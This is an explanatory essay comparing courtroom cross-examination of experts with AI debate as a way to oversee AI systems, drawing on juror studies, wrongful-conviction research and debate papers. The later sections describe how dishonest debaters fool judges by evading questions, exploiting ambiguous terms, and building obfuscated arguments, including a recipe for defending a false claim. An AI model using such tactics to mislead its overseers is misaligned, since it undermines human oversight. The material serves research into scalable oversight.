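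Producing the records only helps if someone can read them. The known error log had thousands of entries, and experts took many months to work through the material in *Bates*. A sub-postmaster accused of losing £20,000 could not have paid for this alone. Even when 555 claimants sued together, legal and funding costs took about £46 million of their £57.75 million settlement in December 2019, leaving them roughly £20,000 each on average.

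## Does cross-examination help jurors judge evidence?

Seema Misra's lawyers could question the prosecution's expert but lacked the records they needed to do it well. A lawyer who has every record still has to convince jurors, who usually know less about the subject than the witness does. Economists have studied when a contest between self-interested parties should lead less-informed people to the truth, and psychologists have run mock trials to see whether questioning helps jurors tell good evidence from bad.

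### When rival parties bring out the truth

*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1985) examines the common belief that competition between parties brings out all the relevant facts. In its model, the parties can hide facts but cannot invent them, because the decision-maker can check whatever they report.

Suppose a seller knows a car's safety rating, from one to five stars, and can prove it, but says only that the car has at least three stars. A wary buyer will assume it has exactly three, since the seller of a better car would have said so. The buyer can work this out without hearing from anyone else, but has to know that the ratings exist and that the seller wants a high price. A trusting buyer might take "at least three" to mean about four, and overpay.

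If there is also an opponent who wants the buyer to think badly of the car and can prove its rating, the opponent gains by correcting a guess that is too high, and the seller gains by correcting one that is too low. Even a buyer who never thinks about anyone's motives therefore ends up with the right answer. The model's main result for trials, as Botelho (2001) describes it in *Strategic behavior at trial*, is that an unsophisticated judge or jury can decide as well as one who knows all the facts if the parties' interests are opposed enough.

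The result depends on three conditions. The buyer must be able to check the evidence, or the seller will claim five stars, the opponent will claim one, and the buyer will learn nothing. The two parties must not profit from the same mistake, or neither will correct it. And the party who would gain from a fact must be able to produce it, or the mistake will stand. The encyclopedia article *Paul Milgrom* gives a stricter version of the last condition, in which the two sides must be equally well informed and both have access to the proof. The defendants in the Horizon cases were far from meeting that condition.

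Botelho describes a later model, by Froeb and Kobayashi, in which each side pays to search for evidence, reports only what favors it, and faces a jury that treats the reports as a fair sample. The jury still reaches an accurate estimate, even if it began with a bias. An example with invented numbers illustrates a possible reason. If 80 percent of the relevant documents favor the plaintiff and each side can afford to examine 20, the plaintiff will find about 16 helpful documents and the defendant about 4. The jury sees the true proportion, although both sides hid unfavorable documents. But if the defendant can afford to examine 100 documents, it will find about 20 helpful ones, and the jury will think the evidence slightly favors the defendant.

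The optimistic result also depends on the kind of bias jurors have. Farmer and Pecorino changed the model so that bias multiplies the jury's estimate instead of adding to it, and so that the scale of the arguments affects how jurors perceive them. In their version, the parties' evidence does not remove the bias and can make it worse.

### Testing jurors with staged trials

Researchers can rarely watch real juries at work. Devine explains in *Jury Decision Making* that the recording of several federal juries' deliberations in 1955 caused such an outcry that the federal government and most states banned access to the jury room. Psychologists therefore use mock jurors, who read, hear or watch an invented trial and then give a verdict.

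Mock trials are useful because the researcher decides how good the evidence is. Suppose mock jurors rate a sound study and a flawed one six out of seven. If cross-examining the expert lowers the flawed study's rating to three but leaves the sound one at six, the jurors have become more discerning, which psychologists call a sensitivity effect. If both ratings fall to four, the jurors have become more skeptical but no better at telling the studies apart. A researcher observing a single real trial could not distinguish these two effects.

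Mock trials also have considerable disadvantages. The participants are often students, many experiments leave out deliberation, and no real defendant faces prison. Because the researcher writes both the questions and the answers, researchers can learn how jurors use the information a lawyer brings out, but not whether a lawyer would have found it. When the defense lawyer in *Caneiro* ran STRmix in court, the result alarmed the analyst on the stand. An experiment with a fixed script cannot reproduce that kind of discovery.

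### Questioning experts about flawed research

In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court made federal judges responsible for screening scientific evidence. The Court expected cross-examination, opposing evidence and instructions on the burden of proof to deal with weak evidence that got through. *Evaluating the Influence of Daubert’s Cross-Examination Safeguard on Attorneys’ and Jurors’ Judgments* (Austin, 2013) points out that cross-examination can only do this if lawyers recognize the flaws in the evidence and their questions about those flaws teach jurors something about scientific method.

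Jurors start with limited ability to judge research. In *I Spy with My Little Eye*, McAuliff and Duckworth (2010) gave jurors expert evidence based on either a sound study or one of three flawed versions. The first flawed version had no control group for comparison. The second had a confound, another difference between the groups that could explain the result. In the third, the experimenter's expectations could have influenced the findings. Jurors gave lower ratings only to the study without a control group, and even then they thought the defendant more likely to be guilty if that study had appeared in a journal.

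Early attempts to help jurors judge research through cross-examination failed. In 1999, Margaret Bull Kovera, Bradley McAuliff and a colleague had students judge a sexual harassment case in which a psychologist described either valid or invalid research. Some students heard a lawyer ask about the research methods, and others heard only questions about the psychologist's qualifications. The questions about methods did not help the students judge the research, and the students relied on superficial cues instead.

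In a study published in 2015, Austin and Kovera got a better result with a longer and more scientific cross-examination. Their expert testified about eyewitness identifications, citing a study that either had a control group or lacked one. Students who heard the detailed questions rated the study with a control group as more valid, while those who heard an attack on the expert's credentials gave both versions high ratings. This is evidence that questioning can make jurors more discerning. But the researchers chose the one flaw that jurors in other experiments could spot without help, and Austin suspected that psychology students might do better than ordinary jurors because of their training.

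Palo Alto University's *Is cross-examination an effective means to educate jurors on valid and reliable evidence?* describes a harder test from 2019 by Kovera and Austin, who by then published as Jacqueline Austin Chorn. In the study, an expert had given a child an intelligence test. In one version, the test gave consistent scores and the expert did not know what result to expect. In the others, either the scores were less consistent or the expert tested only children whom school officials already thought might need remedial classes. The researchers asked 111 judges and 95 attorneys about the evidence and showed a simulated trial to 192 mock jurors.

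The judges' decisions to admit the evidence did not depend on its quality. The attorneys rated the less consistent test lower but, as Austin reports, did not write questions that would expose the problem. Some did write questions about the expert's expectations, although attorneys as a group did not rate the test any lower because of those expectations. So the questions lawyers ask may not match the weaknesses that affect their own judgment.

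The jurors did no better when the lawyer asked exactly the right questions. Even after the expert admitted that her expectations might have made the test invalid, the jurors did not rate the test lower than the sound version. In some versions of the experiment, the researchers had the judge ask the questions in case this made jurors pay more attention, but it didn't help. With 192 people divided among several versions, the experiment could have missed a small benefit, but it is strong evidence against a large one, at least for this script.

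Research on persuasion offers one explanation. In an experiment that Austin describes, students read arguments for or against a compulsory final exam. Students who thought the exam would begin within a year, and so might affect them, responded to the quality of the arguments, while those who thought it was ten years away were more persuaded by nine arguments than by three, even when the arguments were weak. People need both a reason to think hard and the ability to do so, and a juror may have only the reason. Kovera writes in *Expert Evidence* that jurors who enjoy demanding thought seem to understand the problem of a missing control group better than other jurors.

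The courtroom may even make people less critical of research. Palo Alto University quotes earlier findings that mock jurors criticized research less when they saw it in a trial than when they read it on its own, perhaps because they assumed a judge had checked it. In another study, Florida judges were as willing to admit invalid research as valid research. Jurors may therefore be relying on judges to screen research when judges haven't done so effectively, while judges rely on cross-examination to expose flaws in the research they admit.

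### Questioning a forensic examiner about bias

Jurors responded much more strongly to questions about an examiner's bias. Thompson and Scurich (2019), in *How Cross‐Examination on Subjectivity and Bias Affects Jurors’ Evaluations of Forensic Science*, recruited people at a county courthouse and gave them a criminal case that depended on a bite mark. According to Knowt's *Study Notes*, the 225 participants read that someone had bitten a bar owner during an extortion attempt, and that a dental expert had matched the mark to a suspect "to a scientific certainty".

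In half of the versions, the defense lawyer asked ten questions about how subjective the match was. The expert conceded that his field had no formal rules for declaring a match. He also admitted that one measurement of the suspect's teeth was four millimeters shorter than the same measurement in the bite mark. He attributed the difference to stretched skin.

The researchers also varied what the expert had known. A detective's note described the suspect as a gang member who "keeps skating on charges." The expert had either not seen the note because his laboratory's procedures kept it from him, seen it but said he ignored it, or seen it and used it to get the whole picture. In a fourth version, nobody raised the matter.

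Jurors found the expert most credible when he had not seen the note, rating him between 0.57 and 0.74 points higher on a seven-point scale than in the other three versions. They trusted him less when he had seen the note, even if he said he had ignored it. Jurors were also less likely to convict when he admitted relying on subjective judgment. By Knowt's figures, the odds of a guilty verdict were about nine times as high without the ten questions, roughly the difference between 50 and 90 percent of jurors convicting. That estimate is very uncertain, with a plausible range from under three times to more than thirty.

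The jurors saw the value of keeping an examiner ignorant of the suspect's history, which makes Chorn and Kovera's result more puzzling. People can easily see how a detective's remark about a gang member might influence an expert, whereas the influence of a psychologist's expectations about a schoolchild is more abstract. If that difference is the reason, a lawyer may do better to show how a particular fact could have misled the expert than to explain the general principle.

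It is less clear that the questions about subjectivity made jurors more discerning. The bite mark comparison was equally weak in every version, so the fall in convictions may have been justified. But no version had a sound match, so we can't tell whether the same questions would also have discredited good evidence. The questions also pose a risk for the defense, because asking an expert about the detective's note reminds jurors that the police think the defendant is a gang member.

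### Do opposing experts and instructions help?

If jurors can't learn enough from cross-examination, the other side can call its own expert to explain what is wrong with the evidence. In research that Austin reviews, opposing experts have mostly made jurors more skeptical. Brian Cutler and Steven Penrod varied how good a view an eyewitness had of the crime. Mock jurors paid more attention to the viewing conditions when one expert explained what makes eyewitnesses unreliable. When a second expert criticized the first one's research, jurors doubted the eyewitness more but were less responsive to how good the view had been. In another experiment, adding a second expert lowered jurors' opinion of psychology as a science.

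Lora Levett and Kovera's experiments are more informative because they also varied the quality of the first expert's research. In their child abuse case, an opposing expert moved verdicts toward their own side whether or not the first expert's research was sound. The results from their sexual harassment case were slightly more encouraging. When the opposing expert discussed the methods, jury-eligible adults recognized that research without a control group was weaker, but this did not change their decisions about the case.

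Opposing experts do not always cancel each other out. In a simulated age discrimination case, mock jurors awarded more money when the plaintiff had an expert, and adding an expert for the employer did not bring the awards back down.

Cross-examining both experts could help jurors choose between them. Fahs-Beck Fund's *Mock jurors' judgments about opposing scientific experts* (2021) describes a study in which 55 college students heard a civil trial where the defendant's expert had done weaker research than the plaintiff's. Half also heard the experts' cross-examination, and Austin reports that those students gave the defendant's expert lower credibility ratings. But the lawyer attacked the methods of the defendant's expert and only the general credibility of the other. The study had no version in which the lawyer attacked sound methods just as hard, so the lower ratings might reflect skepticism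 toward any expert whose methods are attacked, rather than better judgment of the evidence.

Judges can also warn jurors directly. Many American courts have used a standard instruction, called the *Telfaire* instruction, that lists reasons to be careful with eyewitnesses. Researchers found that it made mock jurors more skeptical without making them more responsive to how good a view the witness had. A version modified to resemble an expert's testimony had no effect. Plainer wording generally helps people understand instructions, so a better warning may be possible. But these findings give reason to doubt that the warning about machine output that the federal rules committee suggested would work.

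### When questioning damages true testimony

Wigmore followed his famous praise of cross-examination with a warning that it can make the truth look false. The American judge Marvin Frankel wrote more bluntly that a skillful lawyer will use tricks "to make a truthful witness look like a liar." In *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination*, Fluet and Lanzi (2026) quote both remarks and use a mathematical model to work out how much harm making the truth look false does.

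In the simplest case, a plaintiff presents some evidence and may have withheld the rest. The defendant's lawyer asks questions that might reveal this. The lawyer wants to win, so the lawyer's best questions make plaintiffs look evasive as often as possible, as long as looking evasive is still a strong enough sign of withheld evidence to sway the court.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that without cross-examination the court would find for the plaintiff in 100 such cases, rightly in 70 and wrongly in 30. The lawyer's questions trip up 24 of the plaintiffs who should lose, but also 24 of those who should win. The court considers a plaintiff who stumbles as likely to be wrong as right, so it rules for the defendant in those 48 cases. This corrects 24 errors but adds 24 new ones, so the total is still 30. In the model, plaintiffs who expect this treatment also put less effort into finding evidence,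 because they are less likely to win with it. The court therefore does worse than it would without cross-examination.

Common-law courts remedy this by letting the witness's own lawyer ask further questions, so that the witness can explain an answer the cross-examiner cut short. Some dishonest witnesses also regain credibility this way, but in the model honest ones benefit more and, given the same evidence, the court makes fewer mistakes than it would with no questioning. The parties still have less reason to look for evidence, so the overall effect could be good or bad.

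In this model, cross-examination only reveals whether a witness is hiding something. The model leaves out one of the best reasons to allow cross-examination, that it can bring in new facts, as Lincoln did with the almanac. But the model describes one danger well. A 1990 experiment that Austin recounts showed that merely asking a hostile question can damage an expert. Students read versions of a rape trial, and in some of them the cross-examination of a psychologist or the victim began with a question attacking the witness's credibility. The psychologist lost credibility whether the answer was yes or no, and even when the lawyer withdrew the question after an objection. The same tactic did not hurt the victim, perhaps because the students felt better able to judge her testimony for themselves.

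Cross-examination can change what witnesses say as well as how jurors judge it. The psychologists Rachel Zajac and Harlene Hayne took five- and six-year-olds to a police station, later interviewed them about the visit, and then challenged their answers as a defense lawyer might. Most of the children changed at least one answer, and they changed correct answers as well as wrong ones. In a later study, this questioning affected nine- and ten-year-olds less, but it still made them less accurate. Tim Valentine and Katie Maras showed adults a film of a staged crime and found that cross-examination made their accounts less accurate too.

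This is a problem because jurors take changes in a witness's story seriously. In an experiment by Garrett Berman and colleagues, they were less likely to convict when the eyewitness gave inconsistent details about the criminal. That is often sensible, but if the questioning produced the inconsistency, it may be better evidence of the witness's willingness to please than of what happened.

Leading questions can also help jurors. In a 1979 study by Gary Wells and colleagues, mock jurors watched witnesses who had identified someone correctly or incorrectly. Jurors who heard leading questions rather than neutral ones were more likely to believe the accurate witnesses and less likely to believe the inaccurate ones, although they felt less confident that they could tell the difference. Still, Austin concludes from the wider research that cross-examination does not consistently improve jurors' judgment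 of eyewitnesses.

### Trials that convicted innocent people

Mock trials don't show what lawyers do when a real expert says something wrong. Garrett and Neufeld (2009), in *Invalid Forensic Science Testimony and Wrongful Convictions*, identified 156 people who were convicted at trials with testimony from forensic analysts and later cleared by DNA tests. They obtained the trial transcripts for 137 of them and found that in 82 of those trials, or 60 percent, the prosecution's analysts misstated the data or drew conclusions the data did not support. The 82 trials involved 72 analysts from 25 states, so the problem was not confined to a few rogue analysts.

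Gary Dotson's case shows how simple such an error could be. At his 1979 rape trial, an analyst testified that Dotson and the man who left the semen both had type B blood, which only 11 percent of white people have. But the victim was also type B, and the sample contained her fluids. The type B substances could all have come from her, so the test could not establish the man's blood type. Dotson was sentenced to 25 to 50 years, and DNA testing cleared him a decade later.

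A lawyer could have exposed this error by asking for the victim's blood type and whether her fluids could account for the result, but someone had to know that these questions mattered. Garrett and Neufeld found that defense lawyers rarely questioned analysts about their invalid claims, and that defense experts testified in only 19 of the trials. Courts often refused to pay for defense experts. One such expert, in the case of Gerald Davis, received $100. He correctly told the jury that the semen could not have come from Davis, but the jury convicted Davis anyway.

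Even when a witness answered clearly, a lawyer could misstate the answer before the jury decided. At Drew Whitley's trial, the judge asked the prosecution's hair analyst whether she could say that particular hairs were his, and she agreed she could not. The prosecutor then told the jury that she had "no doubt" about it. Whitley's lawyer objected. The judge recalled the analyst saying she could not tell whose hairs they were, but he left the jurors to rely on their own memory.

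These cases can't show how often cross-examination fails. Garrett and Neufeld studied only innocent people whom juries had convicted, which excluded any trial where a good question led to an acquittal. Most of the cases were also rapes from the 1980s, chosen because biological evidence had survived. The transcripts do show that invalid testimony could go unchallenged in a serious criminal trial, usually because nobody asked a good question rather than because the jury ignored one.

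### How people weigh evidence from machines

Jurors may react differently to a machine than to a human expert, especially if the machine talks. In *Human Psychology and Robot Evidence in the Courtroom, Alternative Dispute Resolution*, Beale and Lawrence describe an experiment in which people rode in simulated self-driving cars and another driver caused a crash. Participants whose car had a name, a gender and a human voice trusted it more, and blamed it less for the crash, than those in an otherwise identical car without these features.

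Beale and Lawrence worry that a designer could use such features to make a machine's evidence more believable. The experiment only partly supports this concern, because the car was not at fault and people were right to blame it less. But its name and voice affected people's judgment despite having no bearing on its driving. A lawyer who questions a pleasant-sounding system in front of a jury might increase the jurors' trust in it, even if its answers are no better than a printout. Beale and Lawrence also doubt that jurors will understand complex algorithms well enough for traditional cross-examination to work, and suggest that expert decision-makers might do better.

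Judges often overrule risk scores like the COMPAS scores in Loomis's case. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) reviewed research on risk-scoring tools and concluded that the tools have had at most modest effects on decisions about sentencing and pretrial release. One review found that six pretrial tools had accuracy scores between 0.64 and 0.73, on a measure where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. So if one defendant will go on to reoffend or miss a court date and another will not, the tool has about a two-in-three chance of giving the first a higher risk score.

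Because these tools are so fallible, judges are right to overrule some scores, but they need to identify which scores to overrule. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found only limited evidence on when overruling a score makes a decision better or worse. Jurors may behave differently from judges, since a judge sees many risk scores and may learn to discount them, while a juror may encounter a machine's conclusion only once.

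## How does AI debate use cross-examination, and where does the theory break down?

Mock jurors often missed flaws in research even after a lawyer had asked the right questions. In Milgrom and Roberts's economic model, however, a naive judge reaches the right answer if two well-informed opponents correct each other and neither can invent evidence. AI debate tries to create that situation. Its designers can write the rules from scratch, copy the participants and rerun an argument as often as they like, which no court can do.

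### The 2018 proposal

Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly. Two copies of a system each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements, and a person decides which copy gave the most true and useful information. One side's gain is the other's loss, so over many debates the system learns whatever wins, much as programs have mastered Go by playing against themselves. If honesty is the winning strategy, the trained system should give honest answers even without a debate.

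"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of two debaters arguing over where someone should go on vacation. The first suggests Alaska and the second Bali, which sounds warmer. The first replies that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an expedited service takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped earlier could have picked the wrong winner, so the debate ends only when one side has no reply left that would change the judge's mind. Neither side lists every argument for its choice, and a debater who switches to Hawaii halfway through loses, because the switch concedes that Bali beats Alaska. The debate therefore follows one line of dispute through a vast number of possible arguments, and the judge only has to understand where it ends.

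To show how far this could go, Irving and colleagues used complexity theory, which sorts problems by the time and memory a computer needs to solve them. They replaced the human judge with a program that has limited time. Alone, this program can answer only fairly easy questions. If an AI system gives it a proposed solution, it can also settle questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check, like a sudoku. Each further round of objection and reply lets it settle harder questions. With many rounds and two perfect players, it can settle any question in a class called PSPACE, which contains every problem a computer could solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long the calculation takes.

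Counting prime numbers shows how a weak judge can catch a false claim. There are eight primes up to 20 (2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 and 19). Suppose a dishonest debater claims there are nine. It must then say how many are in 1 to 10 and how many are in 11 to 20. The true counts are four and four, so if its counts add up to nine, at least one is false. The opponent points to a false count, and the debater has to split that range again. Eventually it must make a false claim about a single number, such as that 9 is prime, which the judge can check. For the primes up to a million, this takes about twenty splits, whereas a judge working alone would have to test a million numbers.

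The theory makes the strong assumption that the opponent always knows which half is false. Irving and colleagues called the result an analogy and did not expect trained systems to solve everything in PSPACE.

They also ran a small experiment that shows how much it matters to hold a debater to its claim. Two programs saw a handwritten digit and took turns revealing six of its pixels to a judge, an image classifier that saw nothing else. When the liar had to name a false digit in advance, the honest side won 88.9 percent of the games. When any wrong guess by the judge counted as a win for the liar, the honest side won only 74.4 percent. With four pixels, the figures were 85.2 and 59.7 percent. Lincoln gained a similar advantage when he got Charles Allen to commit to saying the moon was high. But debaters who use words have more freedom than these programs, which could choose which pixels to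 reveal but couldn't lie about them.

### What went wrong at OpenAI

In 2019 a team at OpenAI tested debate with people in all the roles (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, *Writeup*, 2020). One debater honestly defended the right answer to a physics puzzle and the other defended a wrong one. In a typical puzzle, the judge had to decide whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. The team wanted judges to be right more than 90 percent of the time after at most ten minutes of reading. Free-form debates did not work reliably, even when smart and motivated judges spent about an hour on them.

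Dishonest debaters often escaped by not answering. When asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the ice varied in density, one debater asked what "varying" meant and then posed a new question. Judges struggled to track which objections remained unanswered. Dishonest debaters also gained an advantage by persuading the judge to approach a problem in the wrong way, because they could then make a series of true statements that led to a false answer.

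The team responded by adding structure. Each debater supported an answer with a few short claims, the opponent objected to some of them, and the next round dealt with only one of the objections. The judge decided the whole debate on the narrow claim at the end, as in the prime-counting game. This made it harder to change the subject, but dishonest debaters exploited ambiguity, because the 250 characters allowed for an argument were too few to define unfamiliar terms precisely.

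In one debate, a debater argued that when air escapes from a floating iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so water spills out of the tub. The debater could switch between two meanings of "the iceberg" to suit the latest objection. If it means only the ice, the ice does displace more water, but the total displacement does not increase, so nothing spills. If it means the ice and the air together, an increase in displacement would make the water spill, but there is no increase.

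Courts worry about ambiguity in testimony, but a witness who says "Jones did it" may not know that the jurors are thinking of a different Jones. In AI debate, the dishonest debater exploits the confusion. The judge can't simply penalize vague language, because an honest debater limited to 250 characters will be vague too.

### Questioning a copy of the opponent

The team's remedy was a form of cross-examination that no human witness could undergo:

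1. When a debater makes a claim, the system saves a copy of the debater as it is at that moment.
2. Later, the opponent picks an earlier claim and writes a question about it, up to 200 characters long.
3. The saved copy answers. It doesn't know what has happened since it made the claim, including which part of the argument the opponent wants to attack.
4. The opponent can put the question to fresh copies a moderate number of times, such as ten.
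5. The opponent chooses an answer and shows it to the judge in place of an argument of its own.

Most of this happens out of the judge's sight, so it takes up little of the judge's time.

Barnes and colleagues illustrate the rule with primes. A dishonest debater claims that there are five primes up to 10, when there are four (2, 3, 5 and 7). To support this, it can say that there are three primes up to 5 and two between 5 and 10. The trick is in the word "between":

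| Meaning of "between 5 and 10" | "There are two primes between 5 and 10" | "Three plus two makes five primes up to 10" |
|---|---|---|
| 5 is not included | False, because only 7 qualifies | Follows from the two counts |
| 5 is included | True, because 5 and 7 qualify | Does not follow, because 5 counts twice |

Without cross-examination, a dishonest debater can wait to see which step the opponent attacks and then choose the meaning that protects it. The honest debater therefore asks a saved copy of the dishonest one to define "between 5 and 10" with mathematical symbols. In the team's example, the copy answers that it means more than 5 and up to 10, so the honest debater attacks the count of two and wins. If the copy had included 5, the honest debater would have attacked the addition. If different copies had given different definitions, the honest debater could have shown the judge the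 contradiction.

A copy might also refuse to commit to an answer. The honest debater can then rephrase the question and, if that fails, quote the refusal when the other side tries to rely on the disputed point. Barnes and colleagues were hopeful about the rule but thought some mixture of evasion and inconsistency might still defeat it.

People cannot be copied, so human debaters had to imitate the procedure. If an answer surprised the questioner, the two sides went back to the original claim, agreed on what it meant and replayed the debate from there. This depended on good faith, since a losing debater could keep asking to go back.

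### Why the rule extends the reach of debate

Ordinary debate can't solve problems outside PSPACE. This is because a computer could in principle determine who would win by working through every possible debate one at a time, using only about as much memory as one transcript takes.

Some problems involve more information than any judge could read. Suppose a program runs for a trillion steps and uses a memory far larger than the debate transcript. A dishonest debater gives a false final result and uses one sentence to describe the memory at the halfway point. Many memory states would fit that sentence. Some could follow from the start of the program and others could lead to the false result, but none could do both. The debater can again wait to hear which half the opponent disputes before deciding which state it meant.

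With cross-examination, the opponent can ask a copy saved at the beginning for the 4,000th digit in memory at step 600 billion. The copy must answer without knowing where the dispute will end. To avoid contradicting one another, all the copies would have to answer from the same complete record of the calculation. The opponent can look for the step where that record goes wrong and show the judge only the few digits involved.

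The judge therefore benefits from a record that nobody could read in full. This raises the theoretical limit to NEXP, a class that includes questions whose proofs may be exponentially long, so each symbol added to the question can double the length of the proof. *Weak HCH accesses EXP* ranks oversight proposals by complexity class, and so places debate with cross-examination above plain debate and several other methods.

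The argument for NEXP assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that each knows everything the other knows. Barnes and colleagues also had doubts about training, because copies of the dishonest debater need to agree with one another while surprising the honest debater, which is a copy of the same system. They compared this to rock-paper-scissors between two pairs of identical players, where partners must make the same move but have no secret way to agree on it. They suspected that such a game has no stable solution, in which case the debaters might never settle into a consistent strategy.

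### How debate differs from a trial

| | Trial | Debate with cross-examination |
|---|---|---|
| Who answers the question | A witness who has heard the earlier questions | A copy that knows nothing after its own claim |
| Earlier statements | Whatever the witness happened to say | Answers to new questions put to an earlier copy |
| Choice of side | A lawyer argues for the client | In the 2018 proposal, each debater chooses its answer |
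| Effect of one refuted point | The rest of the case may survive | The debater who made the point should lose |
| Assumption about honesty | Witnesses on both sides may be wrong or lying | The judge assumes that one debater is honest |

Rewinding improves on what courts can do. Melvin Porter gave different accounts of how he got his marijuana, and nobody could return to the day of his arrest to ask what he had meant. By the trial, his memory and motives might have changed. A saved copy of an AI system stays as it was when it was saved, so it loses no information over time, and earlier rounds of hostile questions cannot wear it down as they may a child on the witness stand. A badly worded question could still mislead it.

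The rule on quoting answers is less fair. A questioner who asks ten times and shows only the most damaging answer can make an honest debater look bad. If an honest debater words its answer badly one time in twenty, at least one of ten answers will be badly worded about 40 percent of the time. In court, the witness's own lawyer can ask follow-up questions to clear up a bad answer. The debate rules let the honest side object, but they don't require the questioner to reveal the other nine answers. It would be better to tell the judge how often each answer came up.

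Barnes and colleagues told judges that one debater was certainly honest, which would also seem strange to jurors. They did this to make the task much easier. The judge can accept whatever both debaters agree on and look for a single lie, instead of weighing two long cases. They argued that the instruction need not be true. If an honest debater would beat every dishonest one under this rule, honesty is the best strategy, and a system trained to win should learn it.

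This reasoning is sound for a fully trained system but weaker for one that is still learning. If both debaters are lying, the judge may not reliably reward the less dishonest one, so the system may have no incentive to improve. Debate may also mislead an overseer who uses it to check one particular answer, because two copies of the same system may share a mistake and the judge is instructed to believe them when they agree.

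Irving and colleagues thought AI debate had an advantage over the courtroom because debaters can choose what to argue. Both can give the same answer, so the rules don't force either one to lie. Experiments usually remove this choice, because researchers assign one debater the wrong answer to test whether the honest debater wins.

Of the theory's assumptions, equal knowledge is the furthest from real litigation. Seema Misra's lawyers lacked Fujitsu's error log and did not know which faults to ask about. Being able to question multiple copies of Gareth Jenkins would not have solved that problem. Two copies of one AI system are closer to having equal knowledge, but even they may not know where an argument goes wrong.

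### Obfuscated arguments

In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* that cross-examination could not stop dishonest debaters from using obfuscated arguments. An obfuscated argument is a false argument so large that neither debater can find the flaw, even if both know there is one.

Suppose a debater claims that 8,633 is a prime number. If it were not prime, it would have a factor between 2 and 92, because 93 times 93 is more than 8,633. The debater therefore makes four smaller claims, that 8,633 has no factor from 2 to 24, none from 25 to 47, none from 48 to 70, and none from 71 to 92. The first three are true, but the last is false because 8,633 is 89 times 97.

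Anyone can find this flaw by trying the numbers in turn. But if the number had 600 digits and two large prime factors, both debaters could quickly test that it wasn't prime, while no known method would find the factors in a reasonable time. The honest debater would know that one of the ranges contains a factor but not which one. The dishonest debater could split whichever range the honest debater chose into smaller ranges, and the honest debater would have to guess again.

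Barnes and Christiano doubted that this particular trick would fool a judge, because testing for primes is so much simpler than searching for factors. But they also gave a general recipe for defending a false statement, F. The debater picks another statement, A, that neither side can settle and that is about as likely to be true as false. It then claims that A is true and that if A is true, so is F. Exactly one of these claims is wrong. It is the second if A is true, because F is false, and the first if A is false.

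The debater can use the same trick to defend each of the two claims, which produces four, and repeat it to produce eight. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, and still only one is false. An opponent who picks a claim at random has less than a 0.1 percent chance of finding the false one.

Barnes had run into this problem in practice while playing both sides of a debate about how far water would squirt from two pipes. It had to squirt equally far from both, or someone could build a perpetual motion machine. Yet an argument from Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure, led to a different answer, and Barnes couldn't point to the mistake. Barnes and Christiano later found that they could construct obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they were studying. They had not systematically tested whether outside experts could find the flaws, so some of the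 arguments may have been weaker than they looked.

Cross-examination exposes a debater that changes the meaning of a claim or hides what it knows. But in an obfuscated argument, the meaning can be perfectly clear, and every copy of the debater can give the same answer. No question will get the debater to reveal the false step, because it doesn't know which step is false.

The judge can't reject every long argument, because many true ones are long too. Whether the argument is true or false, the judge sees one debater who thinks it is probably sound and another who thinks it probably contains a mistake. Checking a few steps helps little, since nearly all of them are correct even in a false argument. The honest debater may have good reasons for suspicion that it can't explain to a layperson, such as experience with hundreds of similar problems. Small doubts also add up. If an argument needs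 100 independent steps and the judge is 99 percent sure of each, the chance that all of them are right is only 37 percent.

Debate loses much of its theoretical promise as a result. Barnes and Christiano concluded that if the debaters have limited computing power, the judge can essentially trust only conclusions the debaters could verify with that power. In complexity terms, the limit drops from NEXP to MA, which covers proofs short enough to write out in full and check. MA is no larger than PSPACE and probably much smaller. Debate would still let people check arguments too long for them to follow alone, but it would not give them the shortcut through enormous arguments that the prime-counting game seemed to offer.

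### Prover-estimator debate

One response is to have the debaters write everything out. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras took this route in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) and proved that the debater arguing for the correct answer gets the larger expected reward, even if its computing time is limited. But someone has to produce the full argument in a form a person could judge. For a large computer program, this would mean documenting every part thoroughly enough to answer any plausible objection in advance.

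*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) instead changes what the challenger has to do. One AI system, the prover, answers the question and breaks its argument into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, only has to state how likely each claim is to be true, not find a flaw. The prover then picks a claim and says whether the estimate is too high or too low. They repeat the process on that claim until they reach something a person can judge. The prover gains points if the estimate was wrong in the direction the prover named and loses points if the estimate was wrong in the other direction.

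Suppose the prover makes ten claims, one of which is false, and neither side knows which. The estimator gives each claim a 90 percent chance of being true but rates the overall conclusion as false. If the prover challenges one of the estimates as too low, it gains 0.1 in the nine cases out of ten where that claim is true and loses 0.9 in the case where it is false, so on average it gains nothing. Under the earlier rules, the honest debater would have had to name the false claim and would usually have failed.

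Misra's lawyers were in a similar position to the estimator, but their general doubts about Horizon did not help her. In prover-estimator debate, by contrast, a general doubt counts against the side that built the argument unless that side can show where the doubt is misplaced.

The obvious danger is that a stubborn estimator could defeat true arguments by doubting everything a little. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require an honest prover to use a *stable* argument, one that small errors are unlikely to overturn. If each of the smaller claims has at most a probability ε of being wrong, then

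P(conclusion is wrong) ≤ ρ × ε

where ρ (rho) measures how sensitive the argument is. Suppose a drug works if most studies of it say so, and two-thirds of the studies do. A quarter of those favorable studies would have to be wrong to change the majority, so ρ is 4. If each study has a 1 percent chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a 4 percent chance. In an argument where ten steps must all be correct, ρ is 10, and in one with 100 such steps it is 100.

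Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved two things about this procedure:

- If the prover can answer every smaller claim correctly and the argument is stable, an honest prover is sure of at least a certain average reward, however powerful or dishonest the estimator is. The rewards grow from round to round, so the prover can make up for earlier losses when a person judges the last claim.
- For any dishonest prover, there is an estimator that keeps the prover's average reward low, while using a limited multiple of the prover's computing power. It learns by playing against that prover until the prover can no longer tell its estimates from the truth.

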